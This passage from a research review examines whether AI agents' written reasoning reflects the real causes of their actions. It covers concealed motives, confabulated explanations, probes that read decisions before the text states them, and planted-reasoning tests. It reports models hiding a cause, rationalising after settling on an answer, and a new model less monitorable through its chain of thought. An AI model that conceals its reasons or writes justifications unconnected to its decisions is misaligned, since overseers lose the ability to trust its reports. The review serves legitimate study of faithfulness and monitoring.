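In a small comparison, Hao and colleagues moved the hateful instruction from the reasoning into the user's message. DeepSeek-R1 again left the name out, but this time it explained that the user had asked it to. So a model may readily state a cause that it can present as an instruction. If that holds for agents, their text will include reasons like "the client wants a table". It is more likely to omit "I have already spent twenty steps on this script", although that may be what keeps the agent working on the repair. This is a guess about agents, because the study tested only list questions.

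### What models can report about their own workings

A model could be willing to disclose its reasons but not have access to them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced which internal components contributed to the model's output when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

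The model's explanation of how it does sums may differ from its actual method because of how it learned each one. Anthropic suggests that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do sums in its head without that guide. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could have missed some carrying. If Anthropic is right, though, the point applies well beyond arithmetic. People have written many defences of what they were already doing, and a model can imitate those regardless of why it chose its subgoal.

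The tracing sometimes supports the text. When the model worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the researchers found the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64, among its internal representations. But when they asked it for a cosine it couldn't compute and gave it a hint about the result, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote steps that would lead to it.

Researchers dispute whether models have any access to their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by recording the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capitals, adding that pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models he tested, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time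 under the most favourable settings, and Lindsey calls failure "the norm".

In another experiment, he made it look as if the model had replied with an unrelated word, "bread", and asked about it. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. So the model's account of whether it meant something depended partly on its earlier internal state, as it should. But the account was also easy to make false, because the injected intention had never been the model's own.

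Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that a test of introspection must be impossible to pass using the input alone. In one earlier test, models had to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. They also found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulated input, so the models may only be detecting that something is odd. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) keeps the visible text fixed, alters only hidden states and finds that the models' reports change accordingly. Both results can be right, because a report can depend on an internal state even if the model can't tell where the oddness came from.

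If a model has no private access to its reasons, it can only infer them from the visible record, and a supervisor with the same record could infer them just as well. The model's explanation could still be useful. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) accepts a self-report as introspection, in a modest sense, if the state it describes helped to cause it, and that causal link can run through the model's reasoning about its own behaviour. An agent that rereads forty steps and concludes that it has been repeating itself may well be right. But these tests concern injected concepts, hidden labels and other simple states, and it is probably harder for a model to know why it chose one course of action over another.

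### People do this too, up to a point

People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. In a study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down.

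Models that defend a list without Einstein resemble the participants in these experiments, but the participants gave their reasons after choosing, so the reasons couldn't have affected the choice. An agent usually re-justifies its subgoal before acting, so its reasons can influence the action. The participants also seem to have believed what they said, whereas the reasoning in Hao and colleagues' first transcript includes the real motive and a plan to conceal it. And if models learn to explain themselves by imitating people, they may reproduce human rationalizations without whatever mental process produces them in people.

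### What developers say about their newest models

The experiments above mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, or open-weight ones. For the strongest current models, much of the evidence comes from their developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. According to The Stack, the system card, a longer technical document, describes the drop in monitorability as "a substantial decrease". Gizmodo notes that a paper co-written by OpenAI researchers a year earlier called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

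OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of coded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and it reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, it concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought.

Changes in model architecture may make it harder to tell whether stated reasons name the real causes. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more consecutive steps of computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were mainly concerned about the precedent, and less about any effect on the legibility of Astra's own reasoning. If other developers add many more loops, models will be able to settle harder questions, including questions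 about subgoals, before they write anything.

These statements are about concealed misbehaviour, and an agent that keeps repairing an unwanted script isn't misbehaving in that sense or under orders to hide it. The greater control over reasoning could still matter, because a model that can shape its chain of thought on request can presumably also write, fluently, whatever justification a scaffold requires. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using written reasoning to discount unreliable outputs, but not to certify good ones. This fits the calculation for re-justifications, where doubts counted for more than reassurances.

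### Leaving out a cause and being closed to a change

In the planted-hint experiments, the experimenters knew that the hint was a cause because the model changed its answer when the hint appeared. These models were open to influence, sometimes far too open, but they didn't report it. So a low disclosure rate doesn't show that an agent is stuck on its subgoal.

Suppose the client writes that a plain table will do, and the agent drops the repair with the note, "A table is quicker to make before 5 p.m." The note leaves out the message that prompted the change, so it would fail a planted-cause test of faithfulness, even though the agent may have an update sensitivity of 0.75. Another agent might write, "The client says a table is enough, but charts will be clearer", and go on with the repair. This note would pass a test that required only a mention of the message, but the agent might have continued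 the repair whatever the client wrote.

An agent may also fail to change course because of something it doesn't report, such as a tendency to copy its own earlier thoughts. Its explanation alone won't show whether this is happening, but changing the client's message will.

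## Detecting the decision before the text states it

An agent's explanation doesn't show when the agent made its decision. To find out, researchers read the model's activations or interrupt its reasoning partway through.

### Probes, steering and forced answering

Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token. In GPT-OSS-20B the list has 2,880 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from these numbers, such as the answer the model will eventually give. A simple kind of probe uses the difference between two averages:

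direction = (average activations before a "yes") − (average activations before a "no")

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before a yes and (1, 1) before a no. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0). A new case at (2.5, 1) is more closely aligned with that direction than one at (0.5, 1), so the probe rates it as more likely to end in yes.

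Steering tries to change the model's answer by adding a multiple of the same direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding it once to (0.5, 1) gives (2.5, 1), which the probe classifies as a yes. If the model then answers yes, and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't have that effect, the direction influences the answer rather than merely correlating with it.

Forced answering means cutting the reasoning short and making the model choose at once. In the chart-script example, the experimenter could stop the agent after its first sentence, add "So my next action is", and measure how likely the agent is to continue the repair. Repeating this after every sentence shows how that likelihood changes. Because the interruption pushes the model to choose, the result shows what it would do if it had to stop there, but it might not yet have decided.

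### Answers that probes can read before any reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe read the activations at the colon, before the model had written any reasoning.

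The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random yes case above a random no case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The last column shows how much reasoning helped one of the models.

| Question | Probe AUC, lowest to highest of five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B without and with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4%, 87.8% |
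| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8%, 88.6% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8%, 89.0% |
| Does the conclusion about an ordering follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4%, 89.6% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped Gemma 2 9B most. This fits the argument that some decisions take too many steps for one forward pass, because an answer that the model hasn't worked out yet can't be in its activations.

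A model may still change an answer that a probe can predict before the model writes its reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sport, although the probe had predicted those answers with an AUC of 0.956. When they substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong conclusion, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, which the probes had predicted almost perfectly.

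Steering the model's lean toward the wrong answer flipped its final answer more often than random pushes of the same size did, and the reasoning often changed to suit the new answer. On one question about sport, the unsteered model stated a true premise and answered correctly, while the steered model wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and gave the opposite answer. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. For example, the model noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then called that same statement implausible.

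An agent that leans towards its current subgoal might similarly write that the client is waiting for the charts. But most of the steered text was less coherent than the Messi example. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label a random sample of 200 steered responses, and 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Only 47 were confabulations like the Messi example, with invented premises that supported the answer. Cox and colleagues also steered the model while it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have flipped some answers directly rather than through the reasoning.

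The effect was much weaker in a reasoning model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the probes did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models decide more in the text, though their steering method may not work well on such models. Most current agents run on reasoning models, so the results from the small models probably overstate how often an agent has decided before it starts to write.

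### Easy questions and hard ones

A reasoning model can also settle on an answer partway through its reasoning and keep writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in the reasoning, they used a probe and forced answering to predict the final answer. They also had a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and identify which answer the reasoning had reached, if any. If the probe predicts the answer long before the monitor can identify it, the reasoning model is writing as though the question were still open.

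The gap measure is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises during the reasoning and how fast the monitor's does. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe was accurate almost from the start, while the monitor's accuracy started lower and rose as the reasoning went on. On GPQA-Diamond, both began near chance and improved together, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, with gaps of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

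How easy a question is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its output, and found that the probe could read answers to MMLU questions earlier in larger models. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

They also checked whether a model's apparent changes of mind are genuine. According to their abstract, backtracking and sudden realizations appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but their figures show a less dramatic difference. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 had 0.020 of these events per step in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 in the rest. So a reconsideration in the text is a sign of real uncertainty, but models also write reconsiderations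 when the probe detects no uncertainty.

It is also unclear whether the text and the activations change at the same time. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, written reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's reading as at other times. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS-120B the text seemed to change first, and the results varied when Boppana and colleagues changed the length of the window. An agent that writes "Wait, does the client still need this?" might therefore be reporting a change that has already happened, or starting one.

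Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses both read like deliberation, but the probe's preferred answer changed in only one of them. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe gave the same option more than 90% throughout. Asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, the model first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading moved to another answer. The probe's high confidence before step 38 therefore did not mean that the answer was final.

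### The commitment boundary

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and science problems. GPT-OSS-20B's confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, by about 4.6 times as much as at the next most influential one. They call that sentence the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. The models often rechecked their answers afterwards in language that looks like deliberation, but removing all of this later reasoning made almost no difference to the answer.

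To test the two sides of the boundary separately, they altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and the later text was removed, and in 95% when the altered numbers came after it. But in the second case the model could still read its intact earlier work, so the comparison somewhat understates the later text's influence. When they altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so the model was still using that text to some extent.

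These figures may be too low for everyday questions, because Scalena and colleagues dropped the cases in which the model answered correctly without any reasoning. They didn't test agents, and they warn that the boundary may look different in agents or not exist.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar pattern in nine open models. They tracked the probability that a model's layers gave to the correct answer and compared it with the point at which the text stated the answer. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the probability had already stopped changing while the text continued. Because the measure follows only the correct answer, a model that had settled on a wrong one would look undecided. That limits its use for studying agents that persist with a useless subgoal, where the wrong answers are the ones that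 matter.

### What a probe might be picking up

A probe that predicts the final answer may be responding to something other than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines whether activations at the places researchers usually read them carry the final answer or only the words the model is about to write. For example, if an agent is about to write "the charts", a probe might respond to that phrase and seem to have found a decision to continue the repair. The paper doesn't dispute the steering results of Cox and colleagues, because its own steering attempt failed a quality check set in advance.

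A separate objection is that a model can hold the information for an answer without currently preferring that answer. In the arithmetic tasks of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes could read the carried digits from the activations, but the model's preferred answer kept changing and usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning. The paper recommends checking whether the model would give the answer if its reasoning were stopped, whether it keeps to that answer afterwards, and whether interventions change it.

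Forced answering covers the first two of these checks because it measures the model's own choice at each point. Its results are therefore better evidence than a probe's of when a model settles on an answer, although the method still pressures the model to choose.

### An agent that settles halfway

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used forced answering on GPT-OSS-20B as it worked through a task much like the one in the experiments of Arghal and colleagues. The model had to cross a small grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. On each turn it saw the current grid and whether it had the key, wrote its reasoning (a median of 1,480 tokens), and moved one cell up, down, left or right. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, usually 20 tokens apart, and recorded which move the model preferred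 at each point.

The commitment point is the earliest point after which the preferred move never changes. If the agent preferred up, right, up, right, right and right at six successive points, it switched three times and committed at the fourth point.

Over 1,276 decisions, the agent switched its choice of move 6.0 times on average before it committed. When Okcu and colleagues forced the agent to choose before any reasoning, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 expected from a random guess. So unlike Cox and colleagues' small models, this agent usually hadn't decided when it began to write, and the early part of its reasoning helped to determine the move.

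The median commitment point came 49% of the way through. In 753 of the decisions, Okcu and colleagues could also identify a sentence in which the agent explicitly stated its choice of move. The preference stabilised before that sentence in about 99.9% of these cases, by a median of 523 tokens. That lead may be somewhat inflated, because they counted such a sentence only if no later sentence mentioned a different move. If an agent wrote "I'll go right" and then mentioned another route while checking, its statement would be recorded later or not at all.

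Before the commitment point, 68% of the sentences described the grid and 25% worked on the problem. Afterwards, the shares were 29% and 45%, and words to do with checking were 3.73 times as frequent. (Another run of GPT-OSS-20B labelled the sentences, with moderate accuracy.) So the text looked more like careful reasoning after the preferred move had stopped changing. A passage can begin as deliberation and end as justification without any wording that marks the change.

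"Justification" may be too harsh a word for some of the second half. Okcu and colleagues could locate the commitment point only in hindsight, and the preference stays the same whether a check finds no problem or could never have found one. An agent that looked at the grid again and rightly kept its move would therefore count as committed throughout.

Okcu and colleagues also tested how firmly the agent held its preference. They stopped the reasoning at 240 points and added a sentence saying that the agent should double-check and that its second choice was the correct move. The table shows how often the agent switched to its second choice when that choice differed from its final move.

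| Probability of the move the agent would finally make | Switched after the added sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. So even a nearly certain agent would usually have changed its move if its own text had called for a different one, which never happened in the second half. But reconsideration requires a different kind of openness. The added sentence offered no new fact about the grid, and the agent mostly accepted it. Okcu and colleagues also made the agent choose immediately afterwards, so it had no chance to compare the claim with the grid.

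In a larger test, the agent again followed its text over the grid. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added the start of the reasoning from another, in which the agent had chosen a different move. The agent gave the move that matched the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that matched the grid 0.13 to 0.17. This held even when they borrowed only the first tenth of the reasoning, and telling the agent to ignore the mismatched text changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases. The early text mostly describes the situation, so a mistake there could lead the agent to the wrong choice. An agent that began its re-justification with "The client is waiting for the charts" might well act on that sentence even if the client's message, still in its context, contradicted it.

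A probe could read how decided the agent was from its activations, but the activations were much less useful for changing its move. Steering towards a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing the activations of the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked in 20.8%. Okcu and colleagues point out that other interventions might do better, so the result doesn't show that the agent ignores this information.

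### Did a fact change the agent's mind?

If the switches in the first half were reconsideration in the full sense, one might expect some of them to follow a corrected fact. Okcu and colleagues therefore asked the model, at each sentence in 46 decisions, whether there was a wall on each side, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers became right or wrong in only 14 of those cases. When the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all six answers were often correct throughout. The switches may have come from working out routes, which these questions don't cover, or they may have been close to random.

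Knowing a fact wasn't always enough to act on it. In three decisions where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked when Okcu and colleagues asked. The paper's title refers to a broader version of this mismatch, which they measure as

belief–action gap = (expected value of the best move, given the agent's beliefs) − (expected value of the move it made)

In one paper's constructed example, moving up has an expected value of 3.95, but the agent moves right, which has 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. In the paper's real data, the average gap fell from 0.467 for choices forced before any reasoning to 0.268 for choices made after it. This suggests writing brings the agent's moves closer to its own preferences. The evidence is weak, though, because the values were inferred from the agent's moves, and they predicted only 45.2% of new moves after reasoning and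 29.2% before.

This evidence doesn't cover subgoals that the agent has already spent effort on. The agent saw no earlier grids or moves, so it made each choice as if it were the first. An agent halfway through repairing a script sees its own work and earlier justifications, which could make it settle on a decision sooner.

### Is a routine subgoal check easy or hard?

None of these studies looked at a subgoal check, so this is inference. Cox and colleagues' probes could predict the answers to easy questions, such as those about socially acceptable actions, almost perfectly in advance. A routine check, such as whether the client still wants charts, seems closer to these questions. Larger models reach answers to such questions earlier, so the problem probably grows as agents improve. The usual answer to a routine check is also yes, so the agent leans strongly that way from the start.

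Without any reasoning, the grid agent tended to favour moving right. When it ended up moving right, its median commitment point came 39% of the way through its reasoning, compared with 61% when it ended up moving down, which it rarely favoured at first. By analogy, an agent that initially favours its current subgoal would commit quickly when it keeps the subgoal and need much more text to abandon it. A scaffold that limits the re-justification to one or two sentences might then prevent most changes of subgoal.

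However, GPT-OSS-20B changed its preference six times per decision when moving around a small grid, which looks easy to a person. How easy a task looks to people is a poor guide to how long a model will stay undecided. A check that has to account for forty steps of history and a half-cancelled contract is probably closer to a GPQA-Diamond question, with the model working out its answer in the text.

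Settling early isn't a fault if the agent took the client's message into account when it chose. The commitment point alone doesn't show whether it did. An experimenter could test this by making the agent choose just before the re-justification and again just after it, both in runs where the client wants charts and in runs where a table will do.

If the update sensitivity is 0.05 before the agent writes and 0.75 afterwards, the writing made the decision responsive to the client's message. If it is 0.75 both times, the agent had already taken the message into account before writing. If it is 0.05 both times, the agent wrote a justification for a course that the message hardly affected. The test only requires a way to interrupt the model and make it choose, so it works without a probe or access to activations.

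## Changing the reasoning or the facts and watching the action

Changing an agent's written reasoning tests whether its action follows that reasoning, and changing the facts tests whether its decision responds to them. The results of changing the reasoning are hard to interpret on their own.

Suppose an experimenter writes "The client is waiting for the charts" into the agent's reasoning while its inbox still holds the message saying a table will do. If the agent goes on with the repair, it is following its written reasoning but hasn't reconsidered. If it makes the table instead, it may have ignored that reasoning, or it may have checked the inbox and noticed that the inserted sentence was wrong.

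### Planting mistakes in the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set the pattern for tests that alter a model's written reasoning. They collected 100 short chains of thought from a 175-billion-parameter chat model for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. They made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning. In a separate test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the chat model continued from there.

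On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when mistakes were planted in the reasoning. Averaged over the position of the mistake, the answer changed in roughly half of the algebra cases and about 7% of the easiest science ones. Without reasoning, the model could answer 82% to 96% of the science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it seems to have relied on the written reasoning mainly where it needed to.

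The result on LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, doesn't fit that account. Reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet it changed the model's answers more than on any other set except AQuA. Reasoning can therefore change a decision without improving it, and an agent's re-justifications could likewise often change its course without helping it choose a better one.

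In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used a similar method to test 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in areas such as coding, maths and law. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each problem. Han and colleagues placed it at the start of the model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. To pass, a model had to keep its reasoning, explanation and answer consistent, or openly explain any differences, both with and without the planted argument. The planted argument also had to change the model's later reasoning or its answer.

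The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their output became inconsistent after the planted argument. Some reached one conclusion in their reasoning but gave a different answer. Others corrected the planted error without mentioning it. The average pass rate was 24% on coding, 28% on maths and 70% on legal decisions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model must repair the mistake to continue a maths solution, but can build a legal argument from many different premises. Defending a subgoal is probably more like the legal case. An agent that starts from a false premise about what the client wants could write a coherent justification, act on it and pass this test while repairing a script nobody needs.

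The scoring rule also penalizes some good behaviour. A model that points out the planted error and returns to its original answer fails, because neither its reasoning nor its answer has shifted. Fewer failures came from lack of influence than from incoherent output, so this can't account for most of the 49.7%. Training also seems to matter. Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B, which fits the worry that rewarding results does little to improve reasoning.

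Outsiders can't easily run this test on the strongest commercial models, because their developers often block edits to the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the planted argument in the conversation instead, the models frequently mistook it for something the user had written. Changing the facts doesn't require access to the reasoning, since anyone can send an agent a different message.

### When the action ignores the text and when it obeys

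In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) used a program to invert the first step in the reasoning of an agent built on GPT-4o, then let the agent continue from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how similar the new answer was to the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases, 96% of scientific ones and 20% of mathematical ones. In one case, the inverted step denied that humans cause climate change, and the agent still gave almost its original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that outside mathematics the reasoning is largely theatre.

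That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. The paper describes 500 queries but reports an audit of only 30 traces, and its figures for the separate domains can't come from those 30, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% at least 12 more. The agent also answered questions largely from memory and had no environment to act in. Most importantly, Khanzadeh observes that in its next steps the agent often noticed the contradiction and returned to what it knew. The measure counts this as unfaithful, but an agent that rejects a false premise in its written reasoning is using that reasoning well.

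In other settings, a model's action follows altered reasoning even when the evidence contradicts it. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, studied models that steer vehicles and robots from camera images. Just before a model acted, they replaced its reasoning with an incorrect version and left the images unchanged. The F1 score for navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

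A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o learned about climate change from many documents, and one planted sentence can't outweigh them. The present condition of a road or a client's wishes today appear only in the current input. Subgoals mostly depend on facts of that kind, so a false sentence in a re-justification could do a lot of damage. Lin and colleagues got better performance by having the model act first and explain afterwards. That protects the action from bad reasoning, but it also makes every explanation post hoc.

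*Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests whether a checklist can tie a model's decision to what it writes. It has models write a checklist or rubric before they decide, edits it, and checks whether the decision changes to match. Stronger instructions to follow the checklist helped only a little, while giving the model access to a tool helped substantially.

### Where poker agents go wrong

The tests above treat reasoning as a single block. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) divides it into steps, using agents that play Texas Hold'em poker. In the main diagnostic, the agent writes its estimated chance of winning, its pot odds, a rule and a decision, then gives its action on a separate line that the game can read. The pot odds are the amount the agent must pay to stay in, divided by the pot including that payment. The rule is to fold if the chance of winning is below the pot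 odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet.

The action contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. A cruder measurement gave 26.4% for Haiku because it searched free text for phrases such as "should raise" and often picked up options the agent had mentioned but rejected. Scanning re-justifications for signs of doubt could lead to the same mistake, since an agent can mention dropping a subgoal without intending to drop it.

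The gap was mostly between the reasoning and the conclusion. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and its pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule, under which it should have raised, and then decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength". Mistakes like this made up a third of the 653 Haiku errors that Wang could analyse. The rest were poor estimates of the odds and borderline decisions. When Haiku broke the rule it had just restated, it chose the more cautious action 99.5% of the time. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically reduced these lapses from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. They made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

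Haiku may have understood the rule and disagreed with it. The prompt supplied the rule, which ignores how many opponents remain, and a poker player might object that it is too crude. But sensible objections should sometimes favour bolder play, and Haiku's almost never did. The evidence is also limited because Wang didn't alter the reasoning in these runs, so the stated decision may not have caused the action that matched it.

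This pattern would be hard to spot in a re-justification. An agent might write, "The client says a table will do, and the charts need another hour. Finishing the script is still worthwhile." The facts are right and the action matches the last sentence, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The small tool-using models that called their search results useless and searched again don't contradict the near-perfect agreement in poker, because they were assessing their situation, while the poker agents were naming their next action.

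### A lock that keeps changing

Unlike these experiments, *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) changes the facts partway through an agent's work. It uses a small simulated file system with three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end.

The opening message lists the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file, but not the new state. If a file starts unlocked, one flip locks it and a second unlocks it again. The full record of messages and commands stays in the context, so the agent can always work out a file's current state. It can also use one of its eight turns to check the file.

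Mouseli and Moayedi tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They also varied whether the agent could see only its past commands, its commands and the short notes in its replies, or its commands, notes and all its earlier reasoning. This separates the reasoning an agent writes before the current command from the old notes and reasoning it can only reread.

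Their main measure is

violation rate = (attempts to move or delete a locked log file or report) / (all attempts to move or delete a file not yet archived)

Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with fresh reasoning, depending on what it kept. Qwen3.5-9B's rate was 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it. Qwen3-8B completed the task about 75% of the time with reasoning and 44% without it, so it wasn't avoiding violations by doing nothing. Keeping old reasoning as well lowered its violation rate by only 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. In episodes twice as long, with seven flips, keeping old reasoning lowered the rate more, from 4.6% to 1.7%.

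This improvement mainly shows that fresh reasoning helps a small model apply a rule. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule on log files 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the last stated value was "locked" and no flip had followed, so the agent had the correct information and moved the file anyway. Testing whether fresh reasoning also helps the model respond to a change requires a different experiment.

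### When an old note goes out of date

For that experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi looked for moments when the agent had correctly noted whether a log file was locked, for example "beta.log is unlocked". They ran two versions of the next turn from each moment. One included a message that the background job had flipped that file's lock, which made the note wrong. The other had no such message. For each model, they used 75 cases in which the flip locked the file and 75 in which it unlocked it.

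Only one version contains a message, so the interruption alone might change what the agent does. Flipping the fact in both directions removes much of this problem. An agent that moved fewer files after any announcement would look responsive when the flip locked a file and unresponsive when it unlocked one, and the two effects would tend to cancel.

The table shows the 75 cases in which the note said "unlocked". Moving the file is fine if it is still unlocked but breaks the rule if a flip has just locked it. The last column gives update sensitivity averaged over flips in both directions.

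| Model and condition | Moved the file, no flip | Moved the file, just locked | Update sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning, no notes | 10 | 10 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, old notes only | 36 | 31 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, fresh reasoning only | 36 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B, fresh reasoning and old notes | 52 | 21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning, no notes | 32 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, old notes only | 33 | 17 | 0.11 |
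| Qwen3.5-9B, fresh reasoning only | 46 | 13 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fresh reasoning and old notes | 40 | 1 | 0.31 |

For Qwen3-8B with fresh reasoning and old notes, the cases in the table give (52 − 21)/75 = 0.41. The agent moved the file 19 times when a flip unlocked it and never moved it without the flip, which gives 0.25. The average of the two values is 0.33.

Old notes made Qwen3-8B more likely to move the file, whether or not they were still true. They raised its unsafe moves of a newly locked file from 10 to 31 out of 75. An agent that rereads "the client wants charts" in its own earlier justification could make the same mistake after the client has written to say otherwise. But correct notes can help. When the note correctly recorded that a file was locked, it reduced Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 19 to 3.

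With fresh reasoning, the same agent with the same notes responded much more to the announcement. Its score of 0.33 was lower than the invented agent's 0.75 partly because it often had another sensible thing to do. It moved the file in only 52 of the 75 cases where that was safe, so never moving the file after a locking flip would have given it a score of 0.69 in those cases, compared with the 0.41 it got.

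Fresh reasoning still left 21 unsafe moves out of 75, and in every one of them the reasoning concluded that the file was unlocked. Each of these files had already been through at least one earlier flip. In eleven cases, the agent even wrote that the job had flipped the lock "again", yet reached the wrong state. Mouseli and Moayedi then labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence and told the agent that each one was a separate event. In a new run, this halved the unsafe moves from 26 to 13 and raised update sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.40. (The figure without labels was 0.33 the first time and 0.27 the second, because long outputs varied between runs, so small differences in these scores mean little.)

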